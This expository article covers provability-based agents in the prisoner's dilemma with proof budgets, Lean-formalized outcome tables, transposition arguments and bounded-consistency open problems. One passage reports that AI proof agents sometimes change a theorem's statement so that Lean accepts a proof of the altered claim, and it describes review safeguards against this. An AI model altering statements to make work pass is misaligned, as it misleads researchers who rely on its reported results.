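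Critch's theorem still holds if its assumption uses a smaller proof limit, such as k/2 instead of k, which leaves room to add lines to a proof. Critch and colleagues use this for the program CIMCIC, which cooperates if it can prove that its own cooperation implies its opponent's. When CIMCIC plays DupocBot, a proof that both cooperate needs only a few more lines to become the proof that each program searches for. If k is large and the original proof has at most k/2 symbols, the longer versions have at most k. Both programs would then find their proofs and cooperate, so the sentence "both cooperate" satisfies the theorem's assumption, and the theorem implies that they do cooperate.

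The same method works for programs that randomize. Suppose a program searches for a proof that its opponent cooperates with probability at least q and, if it finds one, cooperates with probability q. For large k and q of at least 0.5, two such programs both cooperate with probability at least 2q − 1. With q = 0.9, this lower bound is 0.8, or 0.81 if their random choices are independent.

### A concrete proof system

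Critch and colleagues did not choose a particular proof system. Duclaux and colleagues specified one, which they call S, and formalized it in Lean. It is unrelated to the modal logic S.

- The language of S is that of arithmetic, with two additional constants, written here as c for "cooperate" and d for "defect".
- The axioms are those of PA plus an action axiom, (c = 0 ∧ d = 1) ∨ (c = 1 ∧ d = 0). The same axiom with c and d exchanged is also included as an axiom.
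- A proof is a derivation in a standard system of first-order logic, and its length is the number of symbols in it.

The action axiom sets one action equal to 0 and the other to 1, but does not specify which is which. Duclaux and colleagues call c = 0 the standard reading and c = 1 the swapped reading. S cannot prove c = 0, because that is false on the swapped reading. It can still prove that CooperateBot cooperates, because CooperateBot always returns c, whichever number c is.

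To work out matches in S, they use three tools.

Soundness means that S proves only sentences that are true of the standard natural numbers. It can be used to show that a proof search will fail. For example, against DefectBot, DupocBot searches for a proof that DefectBot cooperates. DefectBot never cooperates, so S has no such proof of any length, and DupocBot defects for every k.

Gödel's completeness theorem can show that a proof search succeeds without anyone writing out the proof. It states that a sentence has a proof if it holds in every model of the axioms, meaning every structure in which the axioms are true. (His incompleteness theorems do not contradict this, because a sentence can be true of the natural numbers and false in some other model of PA.) For S, the sentence must hold in every model of PA on both readings. The sentence "For every k, CooperateBot cooperates with DupocBot(k)"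 holds in all of them, so S has a proof of it with some fixed length. Substituting a particular k adds about log k symbols, so for all large k, DupocBot finds a proof and cooperates with CooperateBot.

Neither tool works for DupocBot against itself, because the sentence DupocBot tries to prove is true only if its proof search succeeds. This match needs the bounded Löb theorem. Duclaux and colleagues proved the theorem for S without assuming any of Critch and colleagues' four properties. S extends PA, so it can express every computable function. It also writes numbers in binary, and the argument does not need abbreviations. In place of property 4, they proved a weaker bound, that the work needed to check a proof grows at most as a polynomial of degree 16 in the proof's length. This bound is enough because step 2 checks only a very short proof, of at most m symbols.

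### How large the budget has to be

DupocBot defects against itself when its proof budget k is very small and cooperates when k is large. Completeness and the bounded Löb theorem show that a threshold exists but do not give its value, which nobody has worked out.

The proof suggests a threshold for k that is too high to be practical. Suppose that m is (log₂ k)² and that checking a proof of m symbols takes exactly m¹⁶ symbols. Step 2 then takes (log₂ k)³² symbols, which stays below k only once k passes 2²⁵⁶, or about 10⁷⁷. This rough calculation ignores all constants and uses an upper bound on the number of symbols needed for checking, so the real threshold may be much lower.

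Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, lists this open problem for mathematicians: if the assumption of Löb's theorem has a proof of k symbols, how many symbols might the shortest proof of its conclusion need? A programmer could use a polynomial bound with explicit constants, for one standard proof system, to choose DupocBot's proof budget. As a first step, Levine suggests programming a bounded search in a weak proof system for two particular agents and recording the smallest k at which they cooperate.

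### Swapping the two actions

Critch and colleagues conjectured, but could not prove, that for large k, DupocBot(k) defects against CupodBot(k) while CupodBot(k) cooperates. This would follow if the two programs had to take opposite actions, because DupocBot never cooperates with a defector. Each program is the other with C and D exchanged, which suggests that their actions would be opposite, but Critch and colleagues pointed out that the symmetry is imperfect because C and D are not exchanged inside the proof checker.

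If cooperation is represented by the number 0 and defection by 1, exchanging the two numbers throughout a proof turns the axiom x + 0 = x into x + 1 = x, which is false. A proof about one program's action therefore does not automatically give an equally long proof about the other's.

The two constants in S remove this difficulty. Duclaux and colleagues' argument, which they call transposition, goes as follows.

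1. Take any proof in S and exchange c and d throughout. The rules of logic treat all constants alike, so each step remains valid. The axioms of PA contain neither constant, and the action axiom becomes its exchanged version, which is also an axiom. The result is a proof of the exchanged sentence with exactly the same number of symbols.
2. Define a program's twin as the program with cooperation and defection exchanged everywhere in its code, including in the statement it tries to prove. The twin of DupocBot(k) is CupodBot(k), and the twin of CupodBot(k) is DupocBot(k).
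3. Exchanging c and d in the sentence "X takes action a against Y" gives the sentence "X's twin takes the other action against Y's twin".
4. When X searches for a proof of some sentence, its twin searches for a proof of the exchanged sentence with the same budget. By step 1, both searches succeed or both fail. Replacing both players in a match with their twins therefore reverses both actions.
5. Now let X play its own twin. Replacing both players with their twins gives the same match with the seats exchanged. By step 4, the twin's action is the opposite of X's.

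Step 3 takes some care because S refers to programs by number, and exchanging c and d does not change an ordinary numeral. "DupocBot cooperates" would become "DupocBot defects", but the argument needs a sentence about CupodBot. Duclaux and colleagues therefore refer to each program by an expression that computes its number. The expressions for a program and its twin insert c and d into the same template in opposite orders, so exchanging c and d turns one expression into the other.

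So DupocBot and CupodBot take opposite actions. Since DupocBot cannot be exploited, it defects and gets 3, while CupodBot cooperates and gets −1. The result holds at every k because transposition preserves the length of proofs. S includes both versions of the action axiom for the same reason. With only one, a proof would need extra lines to derive the other, and the transposed proof could exceed the budget.

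Both programs take their default actions in this match, so both searches fail. Yet the sentences they are trying to prove, that CupodBot cooperates and that DupocBot defects, are true. For any particular k, S can prove these sentences by checking that neither has a proof of at most k symbols, but its proofs of them are always longer than k symbols. It is an open question how long a proof that a search fails has to be, and this leaves some other matches undecided.

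Transposition also gives CupodBot's results against simple opponents, without a separate argument for each.

| Match | Outcome | Match between the twins | Outcome | Holds for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DupocBot and DefectBot | both defect | CupodBot and CooperateBot | both cooperate | every k |
| DupocBot and CooperateBot | both cooperate | CupodBot and DefectBot | both defect | all large k |
| DupocBot and DupocBot | both cooperate | CupodBot and CupodBot | both defect | all large k |

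In the last two rows, the threshold for k is the same for both matches, even though nobody knows its value.

The argument settles Critch and colleagues' problem for S, and it would work in any proof system with the same symmetry. It does not cover every system with their four properties, because a system that defines cooperation as 0 and defection as 1 can have all four and still lack the symmetry.

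### The same match without a budget

With no limit on the proof budget, the chain of worlds gives the outcome in three rows. Let p now mean that DupocBot cooperates with CupodBot, and q that CupodBot cooperates with DupocBot. The equations are p ↔ □q and q ↔ ¬□¬p.

| World | □q | □¬p | DupocBot (p) | CupodBot (q) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | true | true | true | false |
| 1 | false | false | false | true |
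| 2 | false | false | false | true |

The boxes have the same values at worlds 1 and 2, so the computation stops. DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates, as in S.

This calculation could not settle the bounded match, because the table contains no proof lengths. Without a budget, CupodBot's search fails because "DupocBot defects" is equivalent to the consistency of PA, which PA cannot prove. With a budget, "DupocBot(k) defects" has a proof for each k, and CupodBot's search fails only because that proof is too long.

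Other outcomes therefore remained possible. If "DupocBot defects" had a proof of at most k symbols, CupodBot would find it, and both programs would defect. If "CupodBot cooperates" had such a proof, DupocBot would find it, and both would cooperate. Transposition rules out both possibilities in S. The two sentences are exchanged versions of each other, so either both have such a proof or neither does. If both did, DupocBot would cooperate and CupodBot would defect, making both proved sentences false.

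Critch and colleagues noted that Critch's theorem extends the results of Barasz and Herreshoff's evaluator to bounded programs only in some simple matches. They posed two further problems to close the gap: finding a version of GL that records how long a proof each box requires, and using it to extend the evaluator so that it also reports the budget each player needs.

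## Machine-checked tables of outcomes

Nobody has yet built an evaluator for agents with a proof budget, so someone has to prove the outcome of each match separately. These proofs are easy to get wrong. Critch and colleagues published a wrong answer to an exercise they had labelled easy, and Duclaux and colleagues corrected it in 2026. To catch such errors, Duclaux and colleagues state each outcome as a theorem in Lean and have Lean check the proof. The theorems fill in an outcome matrix, a table of the actions each pair of programs in a library takes against each other.

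### How a match becomes a theorem

A theorem about an ordinary Lean function can refer to the function's return values but not to its code. Programs in a program game read code and prove statements about it, so Duclaux and colleagues defined a data type, `Prog`, whose values represent the code of programs. A programmer builds a program from the type's ten constructors. The simplest returns a fixed action, `.sim` simulates a match, and `.search` looks for a proof and then continues in one of two ways. Three of the ten are for programs that have only partial information about their opponents.

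A second data type, `Formula`, contains the hypotheses that a search can test. A basic hypothesis can be that one program takes a given action against another, that two programs have identical code, or that some formula has a proof of at most k symbols. Negation and implication build longer hypotheses from these. The symbols `.self` and `.opp` stand for the two players of the current match, so a program can refer to itself without containing a copy of its own code.

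One program in the library, CupodTrollBot, cooperates with everyone except CupodBot. Its definition has four parts.

| Code | What it does |
|---|---|
| `.search k` | Looks for a proof of at most k symbols |
| `(.eq .opp (CupodBot k))` | The hypothesis: the opponent's code is exactly that of CupodBot(k) |
| `(.const Action.D)` | Defects if the search finds a proof |
| `(.const Action.C)` | Cooperates if it finds none |

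An evaluator then defines what each program does in a match. When a program simulates a match, the evaluator evaluates that match. When a program searches for a proof, the evaluator takes the first branch if the proof system S has a proof of the hypothesis within the budget, and the second branch if not. Lean never runs the search, so a person or a language model has to prove either that such a proof exists or that none does.

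Two programs that simulate each other could run forever, so the evaluator also takes a number called fuel, which limits how far it can go. A program takes an action if the evaluator returns that action with some amount of fuel. More fuel never changes an answer, so a program can't take two different actions in the same match. Fuel is separate from the proof budget, which is part of a program and can change its action.

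The outcome theorems all have the same form. For DupocBot against CupodBot, the statement is

`OutcomeSpecA .universal (bot DupocBot) (bot CupodBot) (some (.D, .C))`

which means that for every budget k, DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates. If a result holds only once k is large enough, `.eventual` replaces `.universal`. The fixed form stops anyone from making a match easier to prove by adding an assumption. Each time Lean builds the library, further checks confirm that every pair in the experiments has either a theorem or an explicit statement of what remains open.

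A match between DupocBot and TitForTatBot shows how the parts work together. TitForTatBot simulates its opponent against CooperateBot and takes the same action.

1. By the evaluator's rule for simulations, TitForTatBot does whatever DupocBot(k) does against CooperateBot. DupocBot(k) cooperates there for all large k, so TitForTatBot cooperates.
2. DupocBot(k) searches for a proof that TitForTatBot cooperates. S can prove this by presenting the short proof that DupocBot(k) finds when it plays CooperateBot. The length of the whole argument grows much more slowly than k.
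3. For large k, the search therefore succeeds and DupocBot cooperates too. The theorem is `.eventual`, with both players cooperating.

### Nine programs and a proof pipeline

*Proving Your Way to Cooperation*, published at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, contains an earlier and smaller table. Levine credits this work to Duclaux and colleagues as well. The table covers nine programs, which form 45 pairs, counting each program's match with itself. People wrote the proofs of the 45 outcomes by hand, and Lean checked them.

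The paper builds on this library with a pipeline of AI agents that turns a plain-language description of a strategy into an outcome theorem that Lean accepts. Working on its own, the pipeline reproved 40 of the 45 outcomes. The other five lack proofs rather than having false ones, because Lean rejects any incorrect proof. The test used only matches that people had already settled, so it shows that agents can rediscover such proofs, but not how well they do on new matches.

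### Twelve programs and 159,000 lines

The later library of Duclaux and colleagues has twelve programs, which form 78 pairs. It settles the outcome for 69 pairs, and the other nine depend on an open question about the length of proofs. The researchers designed the definitions, the theorem statements and the overall structure. Agents built on Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of the Lean code, which has about 159,000 lines and 11,000 theorems and lemmas. The work took about two months.

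| Part of the library | Lines of Lean |
|---|---|
| The proof system S, the evaluator, and the bounded Löb theorem with one lemma assumed | 23,000 |
| The proof of that lemma | 96,000 |
| The outcome matrix | 20,000 |
| Programs with partial information about their opponents | 14,000 |
| Reading guide, audit and removal of unused code | 6,000 |

The lemma that takes up 96,000 lines bounds the work of checking a proof. The bounded Löb theorem depends on this bound, which Critch and colleagues had assumed in a stronger form. The lemma amounts to the third law of provability, □φ → □□φ, with a limit on how long the proof of □φ may be.

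In Lean, this has to be proved in detail, though a logician would normally accept it with little argument because checking a proof is a routine calculation. The formulas of S are only about numbers, so checking a proof inside S means decoding a number into a list of formulas, comparing formulas symbol by symbol, substituting terms into them, and confirming that each step follows from a rule. The Lean proof must show that S can verify each of these operations, and must bound the length of each verification. The argument for Löb's theorem takes place inside S, so proving the bound in Lean is not enough, and S itself must prove that it holds for all k at once.

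The library's proof that DupocBot cooperates with itself assumed the lemma until the agents finished proving it. The result is now unconditional, and the lemma can be reused for every later match that relies on the bounded Löb theorem.

### Reading the matrix

Most of the analysis uses a base library of eight programs. The table below shows seven of them. Two are new.

- DBot simulates its opponent against DefectBot and does the opposite. It defects against programs that cooperate with DefectBot and cooperates with programs that defect against it.
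- OBot cooperates only if its opponent cooperates with both CooperateBot and DefectBot.

Each cell gives the row program's action first. The outcomes hold when all programs with a proof budget have the same, sufficiently large budget.

| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | TitForTatBot | DBot | OBot | DupocBot | CupodBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CooperateBot** | CC | CD | CC | CD | CC | CC | CC |
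| **DefectBot** | DC | DD | DD | DC | DD | DD | DD |
| **TitForTatBot** | CC | DD | CC | DC | CD | CC | CC |
| **DBot** | DC | CD | CD | DD | CD | open | CC |
| **OBot** | CC | DD | DC | DC | DD | DD | DD |
| **DupocBot** | CC | DD | CC | open | DD | CC | DC |
| **CupodBot** | CC | DD | CC | CC | DD | CD | DD |

DefectBot exploits DBot, even though DBot appears to punish leniency. DBot cooperates with programs that defect against DefectBot, and DefectBot defects against copies of itself. Two OBots defect against each other because OBot cooperates only with programs that cooperate with DefectBot, and OBot itself defects against DefectBot.

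CupodBot's match with OBot shows why the table needs a large budget. OBot first simulates CupodBot against CooperateBot, where CupodBot cooperates, and then against DefectBot. With a large budget, CupodBot proves that DefectBot defects, so it defects too and fails OBot's test. OBot therefore defects against CupodBot, which can prove this and defects in return. With a tiny budget, CupodBot cooperates with everyone, so it passes OBot's test and the two programs cooperate.

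DBot cooperates with DupocBot because DupocBot defects against DefectBot. The outcome of the match is still open because DupocBot has to prove that DBot cooperates, which requires proving that its own search against DefectBot fails. This problem doesn't arise when CupodBot plays DBot. CupodBot's search against DefectBot succeeds, so it defects against DefectBot, and DBot therefore cooperates with CupodBot. CupodBot then searches for a proof that DBot defects, finds none because DBot cooperates, and so cooperates too.

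A CD in a program's row means that some opponent in the library exploits it, but a row without a CD does not rule out exploitation by a program outside the library. For example, OBot has no CD in its row, but a program that cooperates with everyone except OBot would pass both of OBot's tests and exploit it. DupocBot's row has no CD either, and a separate theorem proves that no possible opponent can exploit it.

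### What a reader still has to trust

Every proof in the library passes through Lean's kernel, a small program that checks each step. As with the core of HOL Light, a mistake in writing a proof cannot produce a false theorem, so readers have to trust the kernel but not the language models.

Lean also lets users explicitly assume a statement without proving it, either by writing `sorry` in place of the proof or by declaring the statement an axiom. Lean projects therefore often report that they do neither. For example, *From Rules to Nash Equilibria* (Ramos and Soria, 2026) reports this for 2,627 theorems about a competitive trading card game. *Axiom-Audited Trustworthy Formalization of Game-Theoretic Commitment in Lean* automates the check, so that its build fails if any of its 56 declarations comes to depend on a new axiom. Duclaux and colleagues use no `sorry` and only Lean's three standard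 axioms.

None of these checks shows whether the definitions capture what people meant by them. Duclaux and colleagues take the basic definitions of formulas, derivations and Peano Arithmetic from the *Foundation* library and add ten of their own. Lean has checked the theorems in *Foundation*, but a person has to judge whether the library defines Peano Arithmetic in the usual way.

| Definition | What it determines |
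|---|---|
| Language and theory | The symbols and axioms of S |
| Proof length | How many symbols a proof contains |
| The box | The formula for "has a proof of at most k symbols" |
| Program codes | The number that represents each program |
| Names of programs | How a sentence of S refers to a program |
| Names of formulas | How a sentence of S refers to another sentence |
| Templates | How a hypothesis becomes a formula with blanks for the players |
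| The guard | The exact sentence that a search tries to prove |
| Substitution | Which players a simulated program sees |
| The evaluator | Which action a program takes |

A mistake in one of these definitions would leave every proof valid but change what the theorems are about. For example, the library measures a proof's length by counting every symbol in what each step derives, so only finitely many proofs fit within a budget. If each step counted as one, whatever its size, infinitely many proofs could fit, and a search that finds nothing might never end. A sensible definition can also differ from the one a reader has in mind. Critch and colleagues measure a proof in characters of text and allow abbreviations, so a budget of 1,000 means different things in the two papers.

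Descriptions in ordinary language carry a similar risk. The eighth program of the base library, EBot, defects against any opponent that cooperates with DefectBot. Duclaux and colleagues summarize its remaining test as whether the opponent cooperates with CooperateBot or with EBot's "simulated self". Taken literally, this would have EBot simulate its opponent against EBot, so a match between two EBots would never finish. The code instead uses a helper program, MirrorBot, which copies whatever its opponent does against it, and as a result two EBots cooperate. Lean would accept correct theorems about either version.

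AI agents can also change a theorem while trying to prove it. *Turing Agent* (2026) cites several evaluations that found such errors, and notes that Lean can accept a proof of the altered statement even if it doesn't establish the original theorem. In its own system, one agent writes the formal statement and its definitions, which are then reviewed for their meaning. For the main theorem, these stay fixed while another agent looks for a proof. Levine describes a related failure, in which a tool correctly proves a weaker statement than the mathematician wanted.

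Duclaux and colleagues reduce this risk by writing the definitions and statements themselves and leaving mainly the proofs to agents. A separate file restates the ten definitions for readers, and Lean's compiler checks that it matches the originals. A reader can therefore judge whether to believe the matrix by reading a small fraction of the 159,000 lines.

### DIMCID always defects

The exercise that Critch and colleagues answered wrongly concerns DIMCID, short for "defect if my cooperation implies defection". DIMCID(k) searches for a proof, at most k symbols long, that its opponent defects if DIMCID(k) cooperates. It defects if it finds one and cooperates otherwise. It is meant to defect first against an opponent that would exploit it.

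Critch and colleagues gave mutual cooperation as the outcome when DIMCID plays CooperateBot. CooperateBot never defects, but that doesn't establish the result, because an implication is true whenever its first half is false. If DIMCID defects, then "if DIMCID cooperates, its opponent defects" is true, whatever the opponent does.

Let p mean that DIMCID defects and q mean that its opponent defects. The implication ¬p → q is equivalent to p ∨ q, so DIMCID's rule is p ↔ □ₖ(p ∨ q). The proof below follows Duclaux and colleagues but makes the allowance for length explicit.

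1. Suppose p has a proof of at most k/2 symbols. For large k, there is room to extend it to a proof of p ∨ q with at most k symbols.
2. DIMCID finds this longer proof and defects, so p is true.
3. S can prove steps 1 and 2 for all large k. By the bounded Löb theorem, p therefore has a short enough proof for all large k.
4. By steps 1 and 2, DIMCID finds a proof of p ∨ q and defects.

The argument never uses q. DIMCID defects against any opponent once k is large enough, although the threshold may depend on the opponent. So a program meant to cooperate cautiously behaves like DefectBot.

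The chain of worlds gives the same answer for a DIMCID with no limit on proof length. The bot's equation is p ↔ □(p ∨ q), and q is false at every world when the opponent is CooperateBot.

| World | □(p ∨ q) | DIMCID defects (p) | CooperateBot defects (q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | true | true | false |
| 1 | true | true | false |

The box has the same value at both worlds, so the computation stops. DIMCID also defects against every other opponent. At world 0 every box is true, so DIMCID defects. At each higher world, p is true at every world below, so p ∨ q is too, the box stays true, and DIMCID defects there too. Critch and colleagues discuss Barasz and Herreshoff's evaluator in the same paper as their answer for this match, and running it on the match would have cast doubt on that answer.

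Modal UDT has some protection against misleading proofs of this kind, because its search starts with the best outcome. DIMCID has no such protection, because it searches only for a reason not to cooperate.

CIMCIC, which cooperates if it can prove that its own cooperation implies its opponent's, does not have this flaw. The flaw appears when a program's response to the proof makes the first half of the implication false. CIMCIC's response makes it true, so the implication holds only if the opponent also cooperates. Swapping cooperation and defection in DIMCID gives another program with the flaw. This program cooperates if it can prove that its own defection implies its opponent's cooperation, and for large k it cooperates with everyone, including DefectBot.

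The correction also settles DupocBot against DIMCID, a match that Critch and colleagues had listed as an open problem. They expected it to be hard because one program's search might fail while the other's succeeds. Since DIMCID defects for large k and DupocBot never cooperates with a defector, both defect.

### What a larger table would cost

A set of n programs has n(n + 1)/2 pairs, counting each program's match with itself. Eight programs have 36 pairs, twelve have 78, and a hundred would have 5,050. The number of pairs grows the same way for the evaluator for modal agents, but the evaluator uses the same method for every match, while a new match in the Lean library may need its own argument. The part of the Lean library that contains the matrix averages about 250 lines per pair, on top of the 119,000 lines that establish the proof system and the bounded Löb theorem.

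Six of the twelve programs never search for proofs, so the 21 matches among them require only simulation, which takes little computation. General theorems can also determine the outcomes of many matches at once. The theorem about DIMCID gives its action against every opponent, and soundness shows that DupocBot defects against any program that defects.

Transposition saves at most nine of the 78 proofs, because it helps only when the twins of both players are in the library. Among the twelve programs, CooperateBot is the twin of DefectBot, DupocBot of CupodBot, and CIMCIC of DIMDID, which defects if it can prove that its own defection implies its opponent's. These six programs play 21 matches among themselves, of which 12 need separate arguments when transposition is used.

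Most of the work involves the 57 pairs in which at least one program searches for proofs. If one program's search succeeds, a proof about the match can include the proof it found. If the search fails, the other program may need to find a proof of that failure within its own budget. All nine undecided pairs involve this difficulty.

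## Matches the provers leave undecided

Nine of the 78 pairs in the library of Duclaux and colleagues have no settled outcome. In each, DupocBot or CIMCIC needs a proof about an opponent whose action depends on whether some other proof search fails.

| Opponent | Search that has to fail for it to cooperate | Undecided against |
|---|---|---|
| DBot | The other player's search when it plays DefectBot | DupocBot, CIMCIC |
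| EBot | The other player's search when it plays DefectBot | DupocBot, CIMCIC |
| CupodTrollBot | Its own search for a proof that the other player is CupodBot | DupocBot, CIMCIC |
| DupocTrollBot | Its own search for a proof that the other player is DupocBot | CIMCIC |
| CupodBot | Its own search for a proof that the other player defects | CIMCIC |
| DIMDID | Its own search for a proof that if it defects, the other player does too | DupocBot |

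A failed search produces no proof that another proof could include. A proof that a search fails, called a certificate below, has to rule out every text of up to k symbols, either one by one or with a general argument.

### Certificates that cannot fit

S can certify any failed search by checking every candidate, but such a certificate can be far longer than k symbols.

Duclaux and colleagues use a self-defeating program, AntiBot, to show that certificates cannot always fit the budget. AntiBot(k) searches for a proof of at most k symbols that it defects against itself. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise.

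1. Suppose the search succeeds. S proves only truths, so AntiBot defects. But AntiBot cooperates whenever its search succeeds, which is a contradiction.
2. The search therefore fails, and AntiBot defects.
3. So the sentence "AntiBot defects" is true, but by step 2 it has no proof of at most k symbols.

A certificate for AntiBot's search would show that AntiBot defects, which is its default action. By step 3, any proof that it defects is longer than k symbols.

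DupocBot's match with CupodBot is a less contrived example. CupodBot cooperates because its search for a proof fails, and the transposition argument implies that DupocBot finds no proof that CupodBot cooperates at any budget.

In both examples, the failed search was for a proof of a true sentence. CupodTrollBot's search against DupocBot is for a proof of a false sentence, and neither example shows how long a certificate has to be in that case.

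### DupocBot against CupodTrollBot

CupodTrollBot defects only against CupodBot, so its search fails against DupocBot and it cooperates at every budget. DupocBot's action is undecided. To cooperate, it needs a proof of at most k symbols that CupodTrollBot cooperates, which amounts to proving that a search with the same budget fails.

| Does DupocBot find the certificate? | DupocBot | CupodTrollBot | Payoffs |
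|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | cooperates | cooperates | 2, 2 |
| No | defects | cooperates | 3, −1 |

CupodTrollBot acts on whether there is a proof that DupocBot's code is identical to CupodBot's. An inconsistent S would prove this even though the codes differ, so DupocBot has to rule out a contradiction in S, at least among short proofs. If CupodTrollBot instead compared the two texts directly, DupocBot could prove that the comparison fails, because S has a short proof that the codes differ. DupocBot would then cooperate for all large k.

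Let Con(n) be the sentence "No proof in S with at most n symbols derives a contradiction". Three steps link the match to Con(n).

1. Suppose DupocBot finds its proof. A few more lines turn it into a proof that "DupocBot is CupodBot" has no proof of at most k symbols.
2. Any sentence follows from a contradiction in a few lines. If S had a contradiction slightly shorter than k symbols, it would also have a proof of at most k symbols that DupocBot is CupodBot.
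3. Together, these give a proof of Con(n), for an n slightly below k, that is itself only slightly longer than k symbols.

In step 3, "slightly" means a multiple of log k for n and a multiple of (log k)² for the proof's length. Duclaux and colleagues proved in Lean that a certificate within the budget would have this consequence.

A rough converse also holds for this match. A proof that DupocBot is CupodBot would contradict the short proof that it is not. So if, for an n slightly above k, Con(n) had a proof well under k symbols long, DupocBot could extend that proof to a certificate and cooperate.

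The bounded Löb theorem does not help here, because it applies only to sentences whose proof would make them true. CupodTrollBot responds only to its opponent's identity, and nothing DupocBot proves or does affects whether CupodTrollBot's search fails.

### How long a proof of consistency has to be

The outcome depends on whether Con(n) has a proof of about n symbols. Duclaux and colleagues call this the bounded consistency problem and know of no answer.

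*Incompleteness in the finite domain* (Pudlák 2016) traces the subject to Harvey Friedman, who showed in 1979 that the shortest proof of Con(n) has at least n^ε symbols, where ε > 0 depends on the system. Con(n) itself has only about log n symbols. Friedman asked whether a proof of polynomial length exists, and Pudlák showed in 1986 that one does for a large class of theories that includes PA.

The lower bound comes from a finite version of Gödel's argument, and its key sentence is essentially AntiBot's.

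1. Let δ(n) mean "I have no proof of at most n symbols". By the reasoning about AntiBot, δ(n) is true and has no proof that short.
2. If δ(n) did have a proof of at most n symbols, S could check that proof and conclude that δ(n) is false. S would then prove both δ(n) and its negation, which is a contradiction whose length is about the cost of the check.
3. So if m is slightly more than that cost, δ(n) follows from Con(m) in a few lines. Any proof of Con(m) must therefore have nearly n symbols, or δ(n) would have a proof that is too short.

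The less computation it takes to check a proof, the stronger the bound. In S, that computation grows at most as the 16th power of the proof's length, so the argument gives a lower bound of about n^(1/16), ignoring constants. For n equal to a billion, this is about four symbols, which is far too weak a bound to decide the match.

Pudlák's upper bound uses the fact that a proof of n symbols can contain only formulas of limited complexity. A theory can define truth for its own sentences up to a given complexity, though not for all of them. It can then prove that every line of a short proof is true, and so that no short proof ends in a contradiction. The length of this argument is polynomial in n.

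Tighter bounds on proof length exist for proof systems that allow naming an object once its existence is proved. In these systems, the lower bound is about n/(log n)², and the upper bound is a multiple of n for suitable theories with finitely many axioms. PA has infinitely many axioms, so that upper bound does not apply to it. Even bounds this close would leave the match undecided, because the shortest proof could have n/(log n)² symbols, which fits a budget of n, or 2n symbols, which does not.

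Unequal budgets can make the match easier. Suppose CupodTrollBot has a budget of j and DupocBot has a much larger budget of k. Pudlák's upper bound suggests that there is a certificate of length polynomial in j, so DupocBot would find it once k is large enough, and both would cooperate. Critch proved that FairBot-like programs cooperate for any two budgets above a threshold, regardless of which program has the larger budget, but DupocBot may need the larger budget against CupodTrollBot.

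A larger budget might not be enough if the opponent searched in a stronger system. Pudlák conjectured that a theory T has no polynomial-length proofs of bounded consistency for the stronger theory formed by adding the axiom that T is consistent. PA+1 is that stronger theory when T is PA. *Short Proofs for Slow Consistency* (Freund and Pakhomov, 2017) points out that proving the conjecture would also prove that P ≠ NP. If the conjecture holds, no polynomial increase in budget would let a program that searches in PA certify the failures of a PA+1 search.

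### FairBot against DBot with no budget

The same obstacle appears when proofs may have any length, but in that case the chain of worlds gives a definite answer. DBot defects if and only if its opponent cooperates with DefectBot. Let f mean that FairBot cooperates with DBot, b that DBot cooperates with FairBot, and r that FairBot cooperates with DefectBot. The equations are f ↔ □b, b ↔ ¬r and r ↔ □⊥. DBot is not a modal agent, because its rule has no box. But the equation for r has one, so every value in each row is still determined.

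| World | □⊥ (also r) | □b | FairBot (f) | DBot (b) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | true | true | true | false |
| 1 | false | false | false | true |
| 2 | false | false | false | true |

The boxes have the same values at worlds 1 and 2, so FairBot defects and DBot cooperates. To cooperate, FairBot would have to prove that its own search against DefectBot fails, which would require PA to prove its own consistency. In the corresponding match with a budget, DupocBot against DBot, both cooperate if the certificate fits in the budget, and otherwise DupocBot defects and DBot cooperates.

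The table does not settle the bounded match. PA cannot prove its own consistency, but it can prove Con(n) for each n.

Giving FairBot a stronger proof system does not change the result. If FairBot searches in PA+1, it also uses PA+1 against DefectBot, so it stops cooperating with DefectBot one world later. DBot then defects at worlds 0 and 1. World 1 satisfies the axioms of PA+1, so PA+1 cannot prove that DBot cooperates, and FairBot defects from world 2 on. Increasing DupocBot's budget against DBot has the same drawback, because it also enlarges the search that DupocBot has to certify.

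PrudentBot avoids this because it certifies in PA+1 that a search in PA fails.

### PrudentBot with a budget

Critch and colleagues asked whether a bounded version of PrudentBot exists. Duclaux and colleagues answered by defining one, PrudentBot(k), which gives each of PrudentBot's two tests a budget of k symbols.

Both of PrudentBot's tests use S, so neither has the stronger system that PA+1 would provide. Against itself, PrudentBot has to prove that its copy defects against DefectBot, which the copy does because its proof search fails. If a certificate of that failure fits within the length limit, only the usual Löbian loop remains and both programs cooperate; otherwise, both defect.

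Duclaux and colleagues worked out PrudentBot's results against 14 programs, including itself. These six depend on certificates:

| Opponent | If certificates do not fit | If they fit |
|---|---|---|
| PrudentBot | both defect | both cooperate |
| DupocBot | both defect | both cooperate |
| CIMCIC | both defect | both cooperate |
| EBot | PrudentBot exploits EBot | both cooperate |
| CupodBot | PrudentBot exploits CupodBot | both defect |
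| DIMDID | PrudentBot exploits DIMDID | both defect |

PrudentBot defects in the other eight matches whether or not certificates fit, so if they do not fit, it defects in all 14. Someone can write a bounded PrudentBot, but its cooperation with itself and with FairBot, which made the original attractive, is still unproved.

Barasz and colleagues noted that PrudentBot's second test can use a system more than one step stronger than the first test's, which widens the set of opponents PrudentBot cooperates with. For bounded programs, the natural counterpart would be a larger budget for the second test. Pudlák's polynomial upper bound suggests that the increase could restore cooperation, but Duclaux and colleagues give both tests the same budget.

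### CupodBot against CIMCIC

Critch and colleagues posed this match as another open problem. CupodBot never defects against a cooperator, so they could rule out the outcome in which it exploits CIMCIC, but no others. Duclaux and colleagues showed that, for large k, the outcome depends on two searches.

| Does CIMCIC prove that its cooperation implies CupodBot's? | Does CupodBot prove that CIMCIC defects? | CupodBot | CIMCIC |
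|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | cooperates | cooperates |
| No | Yes | defects | defects |
| No | No | cooperates | defects |

These are the three outcomes that Critch and colleagues had left open, so the problem remains unsolved. The new result is that a proof found by either search would yield a proof of Con(n) about n symbols long, which links this match to the same question as the others.

Mutual defection requires a proof of at most k symbols that CIMCIC defects, and the shortest such proof would have to end just below that limit. If it were even a few lines shorter than the limit, CIMCIC could extend it to a proof of "if I cooperate, CupodBot cooperates", which is true whenever CIMCIC defects. CIMCIC would then cooperate, contradicting the original proof.

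With no budget, the chain of worlds gives the third outcome. Let u mean that CupodBot cooperates and c mean that CIMCIC cooperates. Then u ↔ ¬□¬c and c ↔ □(c → u).

| World | □¬c | □(c → u) | CupodBot (u) | CIMCIC (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
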